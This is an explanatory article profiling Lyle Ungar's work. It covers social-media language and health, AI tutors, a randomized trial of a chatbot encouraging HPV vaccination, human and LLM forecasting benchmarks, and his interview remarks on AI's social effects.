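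Even a perfect correlation between counties may not hold for individuals. For example, suppose two counties each have 1,000 adults. In the first, 200 young people tweet angrily and 10 older people die of heart disease. In the second, the numbers are 100 and 5. The first county has twice as many angry tweeters and twice as many deaths, but none of the angry tweeters died. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating such a result as a fact about individuals. A British newspaper made this mistake in 2015 when it told readers that angry tweeting could raise their risk of heart disease. Eichstaedt had warned against this reading, telling The Pennsylvania Gazette that the methods "can't tell you who will die from heart disease".

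### Depression, and who the models miss

Studies that link people's posts to their own medical records avoid this problem. In 2018 a team that included Eichstaedt and Ungar used the Facebook posts of 683 people to predict which of them had a recorded diagnosis of depression. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* gives the accuracy as 0.72. This is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the diagnosis above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The project's own announcement, quoted in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*, gave 0.69 and called the posts a "(rough) screening technology". "Rough" is fair, since the model misranks about three in ten such pairs.

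It may also work for only some people. In 2024 Rai and others, again including Ungar, found that they could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White people but not from those of Black people. Frequent use of "I", a common marker of depression, was associated with depression only in the White group. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) accepts the result but questions the explanation that depression may not show in Black people's language. Facebook is public, and people who face prejudice have more reason to keep their troubles for private conversations. Whichever explanation is right, a clinic that screened patients by their Facebook posts would risk missing depressed Black patients.

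### From reading posts to answering people

Ungar describes the tutors and coaches that his group now builds as "socio-emotionally sensitive". His research questions in an older University of Pennsylvania profile already included how to give chatbots a personality.

Ungar also works on explainable AI, methods that let a person see what a prediction is based on. Word lists and topics are explainable because anyone can read the words, unlike BERT, a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers. *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, used both kinds of method. Predictions of depression scores from Facebook posts correlated 0.31 with the real scores using BERT, 0.28 using LIWC and 0.27 using topics. BERT was therefore only slightly better than the explainable methods, and none of the three improved much on the 0.25 reached using only age and gender, which any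 clinic already has on record.

Tutoring is harder, since an AI tutor must judge a student's mood during the conversation and respond to it. Students often give up when they get frustrated. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) describes a system for tracking students' emotions. Three large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) separately rate each turn of a tutoring conversation for how pleasant the student's emotion is, how intense it is and how much it helps learning. The system then merges their ratings, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but three models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. According to the paper, most studies of AI tutors measure only learning, so there is little large-scale evidence on how the tutors affect students' feelings.

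*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people like the sympathetic replies language models write, but that six models from three families all followed much the same template, drawing on a few tactics such as paraphrasing what the person had said. An AI tutor that gives every student the same kind of sympathy could therefore score well on a satisfaction survey while failing to detect which students are about to quit.

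### A randomized trial of a chatbot

Ungar is one of nine authors of a trial that measured what a chatbot did to people's intentions. The chatbot was neither a tutor nor a coach; its job was to persuade. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and throat cancer, or who were unsure whether they had. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups:

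- no message;
- their government's written material on the vaccine, for at least three minutes;
- at least three minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which knew the parent's main reason for not vaccinating;
- the same chatbot with instructions to be conversational and write at most three sentences at a time.

Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. The average before the experiment was 27. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that parents' ratings ended up higher than those of similar parents who saw no message by half the typical spread.

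| Group | Effect on intention | Words shown to the parent | Parents who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | – | 90% |
| Government material | 0.53 | 589–680 | 87% |
| Standard chatbot | 0.48 | 821 on average | 81% |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 373 on average | 81% |

After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, while the government leaflet still had a modest one. No group reported more actual vaccinations than the parents who saw nothing. The trial would have looked like a success for AI if the researchers had left out the leaflet. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, said that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test" (Scheffler, 2026, *Testing AI against public health’s existing tools*).

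The friendlier style did not help, but the conversational chatbot also gave parents less than half as much text as the other chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the amount of information. The gap between the two chatbots may also be partly chance, since their margins of error overlap.

Sehgal and colleagues chose at random which parents talked to the chatbot, so the groups should have started out alike, and a later difference between them is good evidence of cause and effect. The Twitter study lacks such evidence, because any difference between angry and calm counties could explain the deaths. The trial's weak point is that more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, and those who stayed may have been more willing. Sehgal and colleagues filled in the missing answers statistically and got similar results when they analysed only the parents who had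 finished. The trial also tested only one short conversation with a 2024 model. A coach that someone talks to every week for a year might do better or worse, and testing that would take a much longer trial.

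## What Ungar has said about forecasting and AI

Most of what Ungar has said publicly about forecasting and AI comes from two interviews. In *Lyle Ungar on forecasting*, a 2014 interview conducted while the Good Judgment Project was still running, Luke Muehlhauser asked him why the project's methods worked and how far they could go. At the time, Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In a 2023 interview with the magazine of Penn's master's programme in positive psychology, Ungar answered questions about how AI would affect people's well-being.

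### Training, practice and hard work

Ungar told Muehlhauser he "was surprised how much benefit we got from a 45 minute online training", because many researchers had found that a full course in probability does not improve people's estimates. He thought the training helped because it taught ways to approach a forecast, not the rules of Bayesian probability (the mathematics of updating a belief on new evidence). People also learned to use simple models based on a few key variables, and to use statistical predictions whenever possible.

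Ungar thought the key to doing better was forecasting every week and getting concrete feedback on accuracy, including comparisons with other forecasters, rather than more frequent training. This is plausible, but the project's experiments don't test it. The researchers assigned training at random, but by Ungar's account all the forecasters got practice and feedback.

Muehlhauser suggested an app that would train calibration with quick questions about science or history. Ungar liked the idea but wasn't sure the skill would carry over to forecasting, since guessing the height of Mount Everest does not require finding a good set of similar past events.

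He also said that the best forecasters were not specialists but "people who work hard, collect lots of information and think carefully about it". The superforecasters, who updated their forecasts far more often than anyone else, fit this description. But people who score well have more reason to keep working, so some of the effort may be a result of success. The tournament also covered hundreds of unrelated questions, and a specialist on Mali would have had an advantage on very few of them. Ungar's remark about who did best overall therefore does not show that a hard-working amateur would beat that specialist on questions about Mali.

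### Matching the method to the data

When Muehlhauser asked how to choose between neural networks, prediction markets, teams and other methods, Ungar sorted the problems largely by how much historical data there is:

| Question | What a forecaster has to go on | Ungar's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A city's energy use on a given day | Thousands of past days, and known causes such as weather and holidays | Statistical models, including neural networks |
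| Germany's GDP next year | Some data, but politicians may change course | Economic models plus human judgement |
| A coup in Mali | Few past cases and no obviously similar countries | Prediction markets or teams |

His choice of method also depends on how far away the event is. For an election tomorrow, he would put the polls into a statistical model. For one a year away, he would check a prediction market. For one five years away, he said, "No one knows, but a team of experts might be your best bet." This seems slightly at odds with his earlier remarks about specialists, so by "experts" he may have meant experienced forecasters.

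The project's questions covered events between a week and a year ahead. When Muehlhauser asked about forecasts two to five years ahead, Ungar expected superforecasters to be less accurate, calling them "super, but not magic". He also doubted that many funders would wait five years for results. His group was instead working on clusters of questions, in which short-range questions with clear answers are correlated with a long-range or vague question, such as whether China is getting more aggressive.

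Ungar gave no formula, but a standard rule of probability shows how a cluster could work. If L is the long-range event and S a short-range one,

P(L) = P(L|S) × P(S) + P(L|not S) × (1 − P(S))

Suppose L is a war between China and a neighbour within five years, and S is a collision between their ships this year. Suppose forecasters give war a 30% chance if the ships collide and a 10% chance if they don't, and give a collision a 20% chance. The chance of war is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 14%. If the chance of a collision rises to 50%, the chance of war rises to 20%.

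The advantage is that anyone can score the collision forecast at the end of the year. But the 30% and the 10% are also long-range judgements, and nobody can check them until the five years are up.

### Are computers still bad at geopolitics?

Ungar said in 2014 that computer models "mostly don't work as well" on geopolitical questions, because Mali has not had enough elections or coups to fit a good statistical model. This is a problem for any model that learns from a table of past cases, but a large language model does not need such a table. Its training text covers coups in many countries, and it can search the day's news, so it works more like the project's volunteers than like a model of energy use.

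The best evidence that such systems have caught up with top human forecasters comes from the AIA Forecaster, which works in three steps:

1. Several copies of a language model search for information and make their own forecasts.
2. A supervising model reconciles their disagreements.
3. A formula called Platt scaling adjusts the result: log(P/(1 − P)) = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b.

Here p is the forecast before the adjustment and P is the forecast after it. When b is zero, the last step stretches the log-odds the same way Satopää, Ungar and their colleagues did with forecasts from human crowds.

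On two rounds of ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasts, the system matched the superforecasters, with a one-outcome Brier score of 0.108 to their 0.111. But the events had already happened when the system made its forecasts, so its searches could return pages that revealed the answers. The system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, where the system came close to the market price. They say 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part.

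ForecastBench is also only partly about geopolitics. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and these questions resemble Ungar's energy example much more than his coup example.

Live contests have been harder for the machines. Metaculus, the public forecasting site, compared a team of its best forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions in four successive quarters. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

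| Quarter | Bots against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The gap did not shrink over the year, although the intervals overlap too much to say that it grew. In May 2026 the professionals were still ahead of every bot on the site's leaderboard. One bot finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in a public Metaculus tournament that spring, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

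Results from later in 2026 mostly concern other kinds of question. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and all four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Some of that agreement must come from obvious favourites, but it suggests that averaging several models' forecasts may help less than averaging several people's, since Ungar's work on aggregation implies that a group gains most when its members know different things. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a September paper on prediction markets, says language models have narrowed but not closed the gap to superforecasters, though it cites 2025 studies for this.

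Ungar's remark is therefore out of date as a statement about computers in general. By October 2025 many language models ranked above the median member of the public on ForecastBench. By May 2026 only the very best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of the machines, and their lead may not have lasted, because newer and stronger models have since come out. If the trend in ForecastBench scores continues in a straight line, models will match superforecasters around November 2026. The same projection from Metaculus scores gives June 2027. Ungar's explanation has held up better than his remark, because a short record of coups is still a poor basis for a statistical model.

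Some of the project's advice to people also seems to work for forecasting bots. In a survey of bot builders after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts, and the winners who carefully calculated how often similar events happen tended to score higher. Instructions to reason in a "Bayesian" way did badly in two small experiments, roughly as one would expect from Ungar's account of the training.

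### Human and machine forecasts together

Ungar does not appear to have published anything on combining human and AI forecasts. On his university page, he describes the language research and the AI tutors and coaches, but no forecasting project. The closest he came in 2014 was the advice in the training module to use statistical predictions whenever possible.

Other researchers have tested that advice on a large scale. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition in which 1,085 people answered 398 questions over eight months. The SAGE system showed people forecasts from machine models, then combined human and machine forecasts, weighting them by assessed skill. The combined forecasts beat a baseline of people working without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data.

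The competition used time-series models, which extend past data into the future, so its results are a fairer test of what Ungar had in mind in 2014 than results from any language model would be. They suggest that time-series models help people forecast geopolitical questions, even if the models would do poorly alone.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a different way of combining human and AI judgements, using data from the same competition and 21,302 human forecasts from ForecastBench. The method first turns each probability into a yes or a no, which keeps it simple but loses the difference between 60% and 95%. The project's own aggregation methods depended on such differences.

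### Technology as a mirror

Ungar's comments on AI outside forecasting are mostly about how it affects the people who use it. In a March 2016 Emerj interview, *How Machine Learning Builds Meaning from Our Chats, Tweets, and Likes*, he imagined people choosing to have software monitor their words, for example to find out whether they were "turning certain people off". He thought language was often more informative than heartbeat data from a watch. He also wanted politicians to consider how their decisions affect people's relationships and sense of purpose, as well as the economy.

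He returned to the idea on 2 May 2023 in the MAPP Magazine interview *Capitalizing on Positive Technology*. He uses "positive technology" to mean tools, advanced or not, that help people stay connected and become who they want to be. Ungar said he used ChatGPT all the time, but he spent much of the interview recommending calendars, reminders and video calls.

Ungar also said that he co-founded the World Well-Being Project with the psychologist Martin Seligman and Johannes Eichstaedt. The usual account, however, names Eichstaedt and H. Andrew Schwartz as the founders. According to Ungar, the idea began when he was working on flu trends at Google and Seligman asked why they didn't also use searches to track well-being.

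Ungar's biggest hope was that AI would "help democratize education". A poor student could get the kind of college essay advice that rich families buy from tutors, and readers could judge people who write in a second language by their ideas instead of their English. But he also worried that the "rich get richer", because people with better access to AI and more knowledge of it would become more productive. He did not say which effect he expected to be larger.

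Ungar then listed "three enormous concerns":

- **Misinformation.** As fakes improve, people will find it harder to know whether a video is real or whether the caller is really their daughter. He feared that this would wear away the general trust between strangers that makes a society work, and make it very hard to discuss elections.
- **Synthetic friends.** A companion app such as Replika is always available and always agreeable. He compared it to a buttery, sugary dessert, which is good in the short run and bad for you if you have too much. Teenagers in particular might never learn to deal with annoying human beings, and so miss the rewards of long relationships.
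- **Job losses.** AI tools might make people 20% to 30% more productive. "If you're 30% more efficient, maybe we need 30% fewer employees," he said, and he worried that society was badly prepared to retrain them.

The arithmetic in the last point is a little too pessimistic. If each worker produces 30% more, a company needs about 77 people to do what 100 did before, which is 23% fewer. It would cut even fewer jobs if lower costs brought in more customers. His main worry, about retraining, does not depend on the exact number.

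The concern about synthetic friends also applies to his own research. A coach that responds to people's emotions has to be pleasant enough that they come back, and the same quality makes a companion app hard to leave. He wants software that reminds him to compliment his students, and his examples suggest he would draw the line at software that replaces them.

He was less careful about cause and effect. Asked whether changing our words would change our well-being, he said this was "partly unclear and partly, yes", and concluded that better language would leave us better off. He cited research in which people with happy friends are more likely to be happy, but cheerful people may also choose cheerful friends. His own group's studies of social media mostly show which words go with well-being, not what happens when people change their words.

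### Policy and extinction risk

AIhub's *2020 2021 leshner fellows to engage public on artificial intelligence* (February 2020) listed Ungar among the new Leshner Fellows, scientists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science supports in talking to the public. The Computational Social Listening Lab's *Lyle Ungar Engages Policymakers, Big Tech, and the Public on AI* (2021) reports that, as a fellow, he visited Congress to argue for AI research funding and informally advised large technology platforms on content moderation. With the US and China competing over AI, he also called for more investment in understanding the social and political setting of technology. These views on funding don't show what he thinks governments should restrict.

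Neither the 2014 nor the 2023 interview covers extinction risk, the regulation of AI or when AI might match human abilities, even though extinction risk was a central concern of Muehlhauser's institute. The headline of a September article in the Daily Pennsylvanian, *No — AI will not wipe out humanity by 2030, Penn experts say* (2026), is not enough to count Ungar among those experts. An October newspaper article by Sun (2026), *AI has a 0.48% chance of killing a tenth of humanity*, reported Tetlock's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030. Ungar has worked with Tetlock on forecasting, but that does not make the estimate Ungar's.
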